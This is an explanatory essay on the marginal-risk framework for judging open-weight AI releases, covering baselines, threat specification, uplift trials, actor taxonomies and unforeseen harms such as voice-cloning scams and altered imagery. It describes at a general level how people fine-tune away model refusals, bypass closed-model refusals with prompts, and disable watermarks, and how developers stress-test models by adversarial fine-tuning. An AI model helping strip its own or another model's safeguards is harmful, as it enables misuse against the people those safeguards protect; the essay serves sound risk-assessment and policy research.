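# Naming threats and stating uncertainty when assessing the marginal risk of open AI models

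## What does the marginal-risk framework for open models ask?

The marginal-risk framework is a six-step method for judging how much danger an openly released AI model adds to what would exist without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in February 2024, while the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom were all considering rules for such releases. They thought much of the disagreement over open models arose because researchers studied different dangers, compared them against different alternatives, and often didn't say so. The method covers misuse, meaning harm people deliberately do with a model, and leaves out scenarios in which an AI system itself seizes control.

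### Weights, safeguards and release

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, that determine what output it gives for any input. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI and its risks, describes two stages of training. In *pre-training*, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model over weeks or months, producing a *base model* with general knowledge. In *post-training*, the developer refines the base model. This may involve training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning), or using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

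In post-training, the developer makes a model more capable and also trains it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Refusals are one kind of *safeguard*. Other safeguards are separate from the model's weights, such as filters that screen inputs and outputs, or staff who watch for abuse and close accounts.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface, while the developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download. "Open source" is a stricter label that most open-weight models don't meet, because their developers hold back the training code and data. There are also arrangements in between, such as giving access only to vetted researchers. Kapoor and colleagues, who use the term "open foundation models", still divide models simply into open and closed, because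 many of the risks people worry about begin when the developer gives up exclusive control of the weights.

A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but once its weights are published, others can adapt it with far less money, computing power and skill. This is useful to a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines, or to speakers of a language that the large companies neglect. It is just as useful to someone who wants to remove the model's refusals, who can fine-tune them away and share the altered copy. The download also doesn't include the filters that run outside the model.

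The developer also cannot take the weights back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual abusers, but anyone with a copy can go on sharing it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in its 2024 report on open models, gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed out that even Llama-3.1-405B, a state-of-the-art open-weight model at the time, fits on a USB stick. The developer cannot monitor people who run the model on private computers, because it receives no data from them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls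 release one-directional, meaning that a developer can release a closed model later but cannot undo the release.

Closed models are also vulnerable to misuse. Users find prompts that get around the models' refusals, and some companies sell fine-tuning access that can remove them. So the difference in danger between open and closed models is a matter of degree and has to be estimated.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

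Marginal risk is the thing to estimate. In Kapoor and colleagues' definition it is the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or technology that already existed. As a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk at the baseline

The *baseline* is the situation the assessor compares the model against, such as a world with web search, with closed models, or with the open-weight models already in circulation. Marginal risk is the risk with the model minus the risk at baseline. Assessors can rarely put figures on either, but this definition explains how two careful people can study the same model and disagree, since they may have used different baselines.

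Biological weapons are one example. In October 2023, MIT researchers reported that a malicious user could get information from open language models that would help in making a pandemic pathogen, and they advised against letting the weights of such models spread. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a plain-language summary by the framework's authors, calls this study a cautionary tale because it did not compare that information with what anyone can find on the internet. RAND and OpenAI then each ran a study that made the comparison. In both studies, participants with a language model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet.

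Those studies tested early chatbots, and their result does not carry over to later models. For a later model, assessors can use the other two baselines. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned a version for biological misuse and compared it with other models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It scored worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on every in-house biology test but one. It matched or slightly beat existing open-weight models, and in outside tests it beat DeepSeek R1 by about three to five points. An assessor would therefore find almost no new capability relative to o3 but a small increase relative to existing open-weight models.

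For the o3 comparison, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, as a stand-in for what a determined attacker might extract by trickery. A real user of o3 has to get past the refusals and risks losing the account, while someone running gpt-oss at home faces neither obstacle once its refusals are removed. An open model's lower score than a closed model's is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

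NTIA used the most demanding definition, which combines all three comparisons. It counted a risk as marginal only if that risk was greater than those posed by closed models, by other technologies such as search engines, and by open models already released. The agency acknowledged that such risks are hard to assess because most research examines models that are already out. Evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model might be available only after its release.

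Existing open models are also an unstable baseline because every release raises it. Suppose ten successive models each increase some risk by 5 per cent over the one before, and the assessor calls each increase negligible. After the tenth, the risk is about 63 per cent higher than at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and advises companies and regulators to set a tolerable level of total risk first. Developers do rely on this baseline. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company released its Inkling models in 2026 after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. NTIA had warned against relying too heavily on such a finding, because the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

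### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their steps from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out in advance how a system might be harmed. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the practice to four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? The framework keeps that sequence and adds a comparison with what would happen if the model were not released.

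The paper applies its method to two threats. It rates the marginal risk as low, as of early 2024, for automated vulnerability detection (using software to find exploitable flaws in other software), and as considerable for digitally altered intimate imagery (sexual pictures of real people made without their consent). The imagery case illustrates the steps well.

The first step is *threat identification*, in which the assessor names the threat vector, describes how the misuse would proceed, and says who would do it and with what resources. Here the vector is altering pictures with digital tools. The people doing it are mostly individuals, or groups that gather on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target public figures and people they know.

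Then the assessor describes the *existing risk*, meaning the harm that occurs without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping programs. One Telegram bot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.

The third step is to assess *existing defences*, which may be technical, like a spam filter, or legal, like a criminal penalty. Defences against altered imagery were weak. Little could stop people from making the pictures, because the software ran on ordinary consumer devices. Social media platforms could limit the pictures' spread, though, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinated takedowns across several platforms.

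The assessor asks what the release changes only at the fourth step, *evidence of marginal risk*. Sometimes it changes little. An open model that recites biology from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, and an email filter that catches phishing messages does so whether a person or a machine wrote them. Open image models changed more. Users could fine-tune them to depict a specific person, and once someone had shared such a model, people with no expertise could use it. Developers of closed image models could enforce restrictions that users of open ones easily bypassed. There were also documented incidents with real victims, which was true of few other threat vectors at the time.

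The fifth step is to assess the *ease of defending* against the new risk. Defences adapt, and open models can help, for example by detecting disinformation. Defending against altered imagery looked difficult because many of the models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook and could not feasibly be contained. It was more realistic to crack down on models tailored to this purpose and on the distribution of the images. Legislators had proposed penalties, but anonymous and encrypted channels made their effect uncertain.

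The last part of the framework is *uncertainty and assumptions*. The assessor states the assumptions behind the verdict, such as how fast models will improve, how quickly attackers will adapt or how well new defences will work. The analysis of the imagery case assumed that people would keep misusing models already released, even if later ones had robust safeguards, and that some misuse would move to small platforms or the dark web when large platforms acted.

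### Three limits the authors set

A completed assessment is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework has no mechanism for weighing the marginal benefits of openness against its marginal risks, and that it does not account for what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. A developer could therefore have good reason to publish despite a real marginal risk, or to wait despite finding almost none.

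They also restrict the method to known risks. It does not account for *unknown unknowns*, risks that the assessor has no prior understanding of and so cannot list.

The remaining limit is that reducing a risk often requires several parties to cooperate. Working through the six steps can reveal this need but cannot bring the parties together. To curb altered intimate imagery, for example, developers of open models would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share customised image models.

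An outside survey, *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024), adds that the framework defines steps but doesn't set exact criteria for the assessment. Two people could complete all six steps and still disagree about whether the evidence at the fourth was good enough.

### How the idea spread

The paper grew out of a workshop in September 2023. By that December, a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), had called marginal risk, relative to closed models or earlier technology, the critical question. NTIA built its July 2024 report to the president around the concept, cited the paper, and noted that public commenters generally agreed with the approach. The report advised monitoring open models without restricting them for the time being. Some of the commenters, including Meta and GitHub,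 publish or host open models, so they had an interest in a test that excludes dangers closed models pose equally. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has no such stake, also cited the paper's argument.

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* recorded a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right measure for judging openness. There were few results to agree on, however, since the same report observed that most research did not evaluate marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less emphatic, describing marginal risk as "one approach" that is complex in practice. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues, who use the concept themselves, found that most evaluations still failed to compare models systematically with a baseline.

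### Named threats and stated uncertainty

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of them incomplete. All seven identified a threat, at least in part, but four did not state their uncertainty and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk to society.

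The framework's first step, naming a threat, and its last, stating uncertainty, are harder to carry out than to describe. An assessor must name a concrete threat, because nobody can look up the existing risk or defences for a danger as vague as "cyber". It is less clear how narrow the description has to be. If every assessment starts from a named threat, it is also unclear what happens to harms that nobody has foreseen, and whether an assessor could search for them.

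An assessor must also state how uncertain the verdict is and what it assumes. Assessors have more to state for open-weight models, because other people can keep improving a model after its developer has finished testing it. Tse and colleagues conclude that risk estimates are more uncertain for these models than for models behind a controlled interface, and that assessors should report the estimates accordingly. This conclusion doesn't specify what a useful statement of uncertainty would contain, or how a developer should respond to one when the release is permanent. When Thinking Machines published its approach to releasing weights, it listed the effect of uncertainty on the release decision among its unanswered questions.

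## How specific must a threat be, and what does specificity achieve?

A threat specification needs four elements: the vector, the manner of misuse, the actor and the actor's resources. Kapoor and colleagues include the last two because an individual hacker and a state-sponsored team have different methods and resources.

Kapoor and colleagues don't specify how much detail is enough, but their scoring of earlier studies gives some idea. They judged that Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient) identified its threat clearly, because it described low-skilled people who plan the scam and leave the writing to a language model. They were less satisfied with a 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, which discussed creating malware in very broad terms and identified no clear actor.

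### From a vague claim to a testable one

Developers' own risk statements can be even vaguer. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a downloadable model that can imitate the voice of someone it was never trained on. Its developers warn that misuse "could facilitate fraud, disinformation, and violations of personal autonomy". This warning is uncontroversial, but it can't be tested because it is so general. On fraud, the developers say only that the model could help criminals.

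The four elements turn that claim into something an assessor can investigate. The table adds them one at a time, with voice-cloning scams as the example.

| Element added | The claim so far | What the assessor can now work on |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model will help criminals. | Nothing in particular |
| Vector | It will increase voice-cloning scams. | Existing risk: how common these scams are and what they cost |
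| Manner | A caller will copy a voice from social media, pose as a relative in trouble and ask for money at once. | Existing defences at each stage of the call |
| Actor | The callers will be lone fraudsters with no machine-learning skills. | Marginal risk: what these people could do without the release |
| Resources | They have a laptop and no stolen payment cards. | The scale of the added risk, and which new defences would stop them |

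Naming the vector alone lets the assessor look up existing losses. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion that victims lost to cyber-enabled crime. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* attributes just over $5 million of the $893 million to "distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a family member in a crisis. These figures cover only reported losses, and some victims never report, or never learn that the voice was synthetic. Even so, an assessor who had stopped at "AI fraud" would have started from a figure more than 150 times too large for this vector.

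Describing how a threat would be carried out shows how small a part the model plays. In its 2023 policy brief, Stanford HAI explained that a few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice. But a scammer impersonating a relative must also find the victim, keep up the story and collect the money. People ran this scam without AI for years, and Stanford HAI thought it unclear whether cloned voices made it more effective or easier to run on a large scale. At the later stages, the victim can hang up and call the relative back, or a bank can delay the transfer. Both defenses work whatever software produced the voice.

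The actor and the resources matter most for the comparison with closed models. Stanford HAI noted that closed voice services offer some deterrence, because they can require a credit card and trace a recording to the customer who made it. But Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined six commercial products in 2025 and found that four lacked basic safeguards against cloning a voice without permission. A gang with stolen cards could probably use a closed service already, so an open release would add little for them. A lone fraudster who fears being traced would gain more, because a model on a private laptop leaves no record with any company.

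The claim is now that lone callers with this model will deceive more people per hundred calls than the same callers using a commercial service or their own voices. Evidence could contradict this, and researchers could test at least part of it on volunteers, but they mostly haven't. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate speech-generating models, observes that standard testing largely omits misuse such as telephone fraud. The FBI totals don't help much, since they don't separate open models from closed ones. So a good specification can leave the assessor with an unanswered question, but the assessor at least knows which experiment would answer it.

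The same exercise often moves attention away from the model. For spear-phishing, Stanford HAI's brief pointed out that the email's text is usually harmless and the danger lies in the attached or linked malware, which browsers and operating systems already try to block. For disinformation, the difficult part is distribution, which online platforms control. Such findings identify where a defence could act, but an assessor still has to check that the defence exists and works.

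### The dispute over the MIT biosecurity study

A study can name its threat clearly and still start an unproductive argument. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, October 2023), an MIT biosecurity study, describes a hackathon whose participants tried to find out how to obtain a pandemic virus. They typed openly malicious requests into the base version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and into a copy tuned to remove its refusals. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however thoroughly developers safeguarded them.

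Critics replied that the information was already public, and Stanford HAI's brief pointed to Wikipedia and the US National Academies as sources. *Propaganda or Science*, an online essay, similarly complained that much of the evidence on biological risk in a policy paper arguing for a ban on powerful open models came from a single "experiment" with no control group.

Kapoor and colleagues cite the dispute as an example of researchers reaching opposite conclusions because nobody had spelled out the marginal risk. Both sides could be right, since a model can supply accurate information that is also online. The two sides were also partly discussing different models. The hackathon tested Llama 2, but the study's conclusion was about its successors, so an objection to the test doesn't refute the conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues faulted the study for not stating its assumptions about how capabilities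 would develop.

They did not fault its threat identification, which named people without training who might obtain and create pandemic pathogens. This detail is useful because it determines what kind of evidence could settle the matter. If the actor is a novice, the evidence must show whether novices do better with a model than with a search engine; showing that a fact appears in a journal somewhere isn't enough. Researchers call this difference *uplift*, meaning the improvement in a person's success at a task when they have the model, compared with a stated alternative.

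Measuring uplift requires a control group, which the hackathon lacked. The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* had one. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 student-level participants, then randomly assigned members of each group to work with or without a model. Neither this trial nor RAND's found a significant advantage from the chatbots of the time.

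Later models have done better. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices who had only internet search. This result supports what Gopal and colleagues expected of future models. It doesn't establish a marginal risk from openness, because the models Zhang lists were closed, and answering questions is very different from producing a pathogen. Kapoor and colleagues made the second point in 2024, noting that access to information might not be the main barrier. Someone would still need laboratory skill, equipment and materials, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers.

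### When the details count against release

Specifying a threat gives sceptics more details to dispute, but it can also strengthen the case that a model adds risk. Such details led Kapoor and colleagues to find considerable marginal risk in the case of altered intimate images. A sceptic could answer the general complaint that image generators enable abuse by pointing out that Photoshop does too. That reply does not answer the specific complaint that someone can adapt an image generator to a particular victim and give it to people with no skill, because nobody could do this with Photoshop.

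Of the seven earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues scored, only one completed every step, and it also concerned a serious harm from open models. In 2023 Thiel and colleagues studied computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They first established that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1 per cent of such material on the forums they examined. Then they traced how open image models would change this. Offenders could make new images of children who had already suffered abuse, or claim that real photographs were synthetic. Moderators and police would have to search through more and more lifelike fakes to find real victims. Thiel and colleagues also showed that most of the generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available model, and that users had disabled its watermarking.

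These findings affected the policy advice. Stanford HAI's *Response NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a submission to the US government, set intimate images and child abuse material apart from other misuse risks. For those other risks, it called for substantial empirical evidence before governments imposed substantive requirements on developers. Stanford HAI's earlier brief observed that a popular remedy, licensing only the models that take enormous computing power to train, would miss the image generators causing this harm because they need far less.

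### The problem of grain

This leaves open how finely an assessor should divide threats, but "cybersecurity" is too coarse. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump different cyber threats together. They limit their own 2024 finding of low marginal risk to automated vulnerability detection and say that malware creation needs a separate analysis. Malware was the main cyber threat in the paper by Seger and colleagues, so the 2024 finding doesn't cover that threat, although a reader who thinks of both as "cyber risk" could easily assume it does.

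An assessor can also divide threats too finely. Distress scams make up about 0.02 per cent of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to cyber-enabled crime, so anyone looking at them alone might call an increase negligible. They could say the same of AI-assisted romance scams, which SecureWorld puts at $19 million, and so on until they had dismissed all $893 million piece by piece. These figures are total losses, not losses added by open models, but added risks accumulate in the same way. If an assessor accepts every threat whose added risk is below some limit *t*, then *n* accepted threats can together add almost *n* × *t*. Splitting one threat into ten makes each part easier to accept but doesn't reduce the total risk. The "boiling frog" problem is similar, but its small increases come from successive releases rather than a single model.

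Adding detail to a scenario also lowers its probability, because the detailed version is only one of the ways the broader scenario could happen. An assessor who requires a full story and then estimates the chance of exactly that story will therefore underestimate the risk. The FBI has observed that distress scammers, who used to target grandparents, now impersonate a wider range of relatives and friends. A threat specification that mentioned only grandparents would have covered the early cases but missed the later ones.

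Analysts can reasonably stop dividing a threat when the remaining cases share a baseline, a type of actor and a set of defences. They can assess voice-cloning calls to grandparents and siblings together, since ringing the impersonated relative defeats both. They should assess vulnerability detection and malware separately, partly because defenders use vulnerability detection to repair their own software. After assessing each group, analysts have to add the results and compare the total with what is tolerable. However, a fraudster who takes up voice cloning may give up another scam, in which case adding the increases estimated for each would overstate the harm.

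### Describing the actor

Small differences between actors can matter more than access to a model. Walsh (2024) reports that RAND added a team with a lot of language model experience partway through its biological study, because some of the original teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. The new team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that a team's composition appeared to explain more of the variation in results than its access to a model.

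Developers rarely describe actors precisely enough to take account of this. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the safety policies of twelve AI developers, as of April 2026. A few were concrete, such as the coding company Magic's description of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other developers wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published nothing of the kind, although they have the least control over their models after release.

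Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. Most of the tiers come from existing theories and classifications, such as models of how people acquire skill or how terrorist groups organise. For money and time, Zhang relied mainly on data, such as what terrorists and criminals have spent. The table gives the ends of each scale and the tiers Zhang assigns to two invented actors.

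| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Radicalised graduate researcher | Criminal group of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Extends what the field thinks possible | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
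| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Six months or more | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These two actors require different tests, even though a policy might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already knows microbiology, so a test should recruit people with similar training and measure whether the model helps them plan. The criminals know little about their target, so a test should measure how much the model speeds up their research. Zhang argues that without a shared description of the actor, each laboratory is measuring "a delta against a different zero". Suppose a model raises novices' scores on a task from 10 to 40 per cent and experts' scores from 80 to 85 per cent. A team testing novices could report an uplift of 30 points, while a team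 testing experts could report an uplift of 5.

The taxonomy covers only offensive cyber operations and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a voice-cloning scam falls outside it. It also allows 12,500 different profiles, far more than anyone could test, which again raises the question of how specific a threat should be. Although the tiers are numbered, assigning them takes judgement, and two assessors could easily disagree about some cases. Zhang describes the graduate researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which fits the lowest tier of technical skill, but places this person in the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. The criminal group rents its infrastructure, but Zhang assigns it the tier for infrastructure that the actor controls.

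Tse and colleagues use a simpler scale, based on what people can do to an open-weight model. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on ready-made tools and published tricks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build it into larger automated systems. Well-resourced actors have about as much expertise, data and computing power as a company that develops such models.

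Tse and colleagues reject assessing each tier separately, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then download. They consider this interaction more important than any tier on its own. Once somebody has shared an altered model, the relevant question is what ordinary users could do with the best version available to them, even if they couldn't have removed the safeguards themselves.

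The download mainly passes on technical skill with AI. It does not give the recipient more money, equipment or patience. It therefore helps a great deal with a fake distress call, which requires little else, and much less with a biological weapon, which still requires a laboratory. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so an ordinary user may be unable to run an altered copy unless somebody hosts it.

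A threat specification for an open-weight model therefore has to cover whoever alters the model, whoever distributes or hosts it, and whoever uses it. With altered intimate images, these are often different people, so a site that hosts the tuned models can be a place to intervene even when the users are hard to trace.

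## Does requiring a named threat leave out harms nobody has foreseen?

An assessor can only specify a threat that somebody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, which is why they exclude unknown unknowns from their framework. Their concession gives rise to an objection to the whole method:

1. An assessor who follows the framework assesses only the threats on a list.
2. Some of the harms that a release will cause are on nobody's list at the time.
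3. A harm that nobody assesses adds nothing to the verdict, which amounts to counting it as zero.
4. Therefore the verdict understates the marginal risk.

Premise 1 is true, but assessors can leave a harm off the list for reasons other than lack of foresight. Kapoor and colleagues obviously knew about accidents and AI takeover, but excluded them by limiting their framework to deliberate misuse. An assessor can correct omissions like these by widening the scope. The objection is interesting only if serious harms also come from sources nobody had considered.

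### Four kinds of gap

Premise 2 is harder to judge because people use "unforeseen" for four different situations.

In one case, the assessor knows the threat but has no data. A voice-cloning scam is easy to describe, but researchers have barely measured whether an open model makes the calls more successful. The framework can accommodate this because the assessor reports at the fourth step that the evidence is missing and states at the sixth what they assumed in its place to reach a verdict.

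A known threat can also turn out to be worse than estimated because a model can do more than anyone expected. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) judged in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that it was still difficult to make OpenAI's language model GPT-2 write convincing template messages without a lot of human supervision. Anyone who rated phishing as a minor threat for that reason would already have had it on their list, but would have had to raise the rating once somebody solved the problem, for instance by training the model further.

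Unknown unknowns, in the proper sense, are threats that nobody has described at all. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a paper on how people perceive risk, gives the example of the insecticide DDT, which came into widespread use before scientists had considered the side effects that later damaged its reputation.

Finally, a harm can arise from several releases or systems together. Suppose one developer publishes a voice-cloning model and another publishes a model that can hold a fluent phone conversation. A scammer with both can automate thousands of calls, while a scammer with only one still has to do part of the work on each call. Say the added harm is 0 with either model alone and 10 with both. If the two developers assess their models at the same time, each against a world that contains neither, both will correctly report zero. If they release one after the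 other, the second developer will find the full 10.

Engineers have faced the same difficulty. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were not physically separated. Tse and colleagues similarly warn that if many AI applications rest on a few open base models, one flaw can make them all fail together, and the developer can't install a fix in other people's copies. Kapoor and colleagues expect openness to make such shared failures less likely, because people customise open models and the resulting applications may differ more. An assessor can't settle this disagreement by examining one model and one threat at a time.

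The objection applies to unforeseen threats and to combinations of threats. Missing data and surprising capabilities can make a verdict just as wrong, but naming more threats wouldn't help with either.

### What OpenAI foresaw about GPT-2

GPT-2 is a good test of premise 2 because OpenAI wrote down its fears before it released the full model. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest version. Solaiman and colleagues explain that OpenAI held back the others because people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November.

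During those nine months OpenAI watched websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found no direct misuse of GPT-2, only talk of it by people who seemed to know little about machine learning. They thought state-backed groups were the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse the model, but such groups are difficult to observe. With the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

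Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later moved to the AI company Anthropic, reviewed the predictions in June 2024. He concluded that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but later than the company expected and mostly with much better models, and that as of 2024 it had mattered less than the company feared. Clark thought the most disruptive use of language models was probably one OpenAI had not listed, producing low-grade text to make money online. The February announcement mentioned "other applications we can't yet anticipate", but nobody can prepare a defence against an unspecified application.

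An assessor using Kapoor and colleagues' framework might have left out the low-grade text even if they had foreseen it. The people who publish it generally want advertising income and don't intend to harm anyone, so publishing it isn't clearly misuse.

Clark also thinks OpenAI imagined the wrong actor. Its staff had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology, although few organisations had comparable skill. Much of the disruptive use came only after products such as ChatGPT made the technology very simple to use. Solaiman and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2019, but OpenAI underrated it. They wrote that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse the technology, as the DeepFakes app had done for fake video, and that nobody could say exactly when this might happen. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's more general conclusion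 that people who understand a technology can predict what will go wrong, but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how badly.

People still dispute whether OpenAI worried too much about GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), the company later argued that its concerns about misuse had proved overblown. Miles Brundage, its former policy lead and a co-author of the 2019 report, accused it of rewriting its history. OpenAI seems to have left one disruptive use off its list and exaggerated how soon the others would arrive, and both errors matter for the objection.

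### What people knew before Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, the open image model released in 2022, did serious harm much sooner. People used it and models like it to make sexual images of real people and material depicting child abuse. Neither harm required a new category of threat, because people had been making fake intimate pictures with older tools for years. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues used the DeepFakes app as a familiar example of an easy tool enabling misuse. Anyone listing the dangers of an image generator in 2022 had good reason to include altered intimate images, and could easily have extended that concern to images of children.

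An assessor could more easily have failed to foresee that people would share models tuned to a particular victim, or who would use them. Kapoor and colleagues report that within about two years people had made vast amounts of this imagery with open models. Some of the perpetrators were teenagers. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* contrasts a foreign agent who uses deepfakes to disrupt an election with high-school children everywhere being able to make a fake video of a classmate, and treats the second as a magnified risk. An assessor who had pictured only foreign agents, or anonymous groups on Telegram, would have identified the right vector but been wrong about who would use it.

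The volume of harmful material was also hard to foresee, and a large volume can defeat a defence that works well against a smaller one. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI-generated child abuse material may overwhelm the police. Yet the tiny share of photorealistic generated images that Thiel and colleagues found on forums in 2023 would, on its own, have given little warning of this.

Premise 2 is therefore true, but in these two examples most of the recorded harms already had names. People were wrong mainly about timing, scale and ease of use. This gives some support for requiring a named threat, but also a reason to distrust the predicted details. However, two well-known releases are a small sample, and we can only count harms that somebody has since noticed.

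### How people treat whatever is off the list

Premise 3 is a psychological claim rather than a logical one, because an assessor could finish the list and then add an allowance for everything missing from it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested in 1978 whether people make a large enough allowance.

They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, to show why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch shown. Everyone was also warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

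Deleting branches from the diagram doesn't change why a car fails to start, so "all other problems" should have taken over the whole share of the deleted branches. With the full tree, students attributed 19.5 per cent of failures to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to "other". With the first three branches deleted, "other" should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it rose only to 14.0. The table gives the results that Slovic and colleagues report.

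| Who took part | Branches removed | Number of people | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

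People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Students who saw the first shortened tree put the battery at 43.2 per cent, up from 26.4, and the fuel system at 30.9, up from 19.3.

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as everyone else. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the deleted share to "other", compared with 16 per cent for students with the same tree. But there were only 16 mechanics, and they still left out more than half of the deleted share.

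Because the answers had to add up to 100, this experiment could show only how people divided the failures among causes. A second study came closer to testing premise 3. Leaving causes off the tree also lowered people's estimates of how likely starting failures were from all causes combined.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that participants underestimated the likelihood of causes missing from the fault tree mainly because of *availability*, meaning that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ambiguity about which causes belonged in which category added to the effect. The study also varied how credible the story behind the tree was, to test whether participants were sensibly assuming that whoever drew it had included the important causes. Credibility accounted for none of the underestimation.

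Cars are very different from AI models, and the deleted causes were ordinary ones that a mechanic knows well. The experiment is therefore about people overlooking things they already know. They would probably do no better with harms that nobody has yet imagined. The researchers also compared people's answers with other people's answers, not with how often cars really fail for each reason.

This suggests that adding a line for "other risks" to an AI assessment solves only part of the problem. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* includes a warning not to consider its list of risks comprehensive, but a similar warning did little to help readers of the fault tree.

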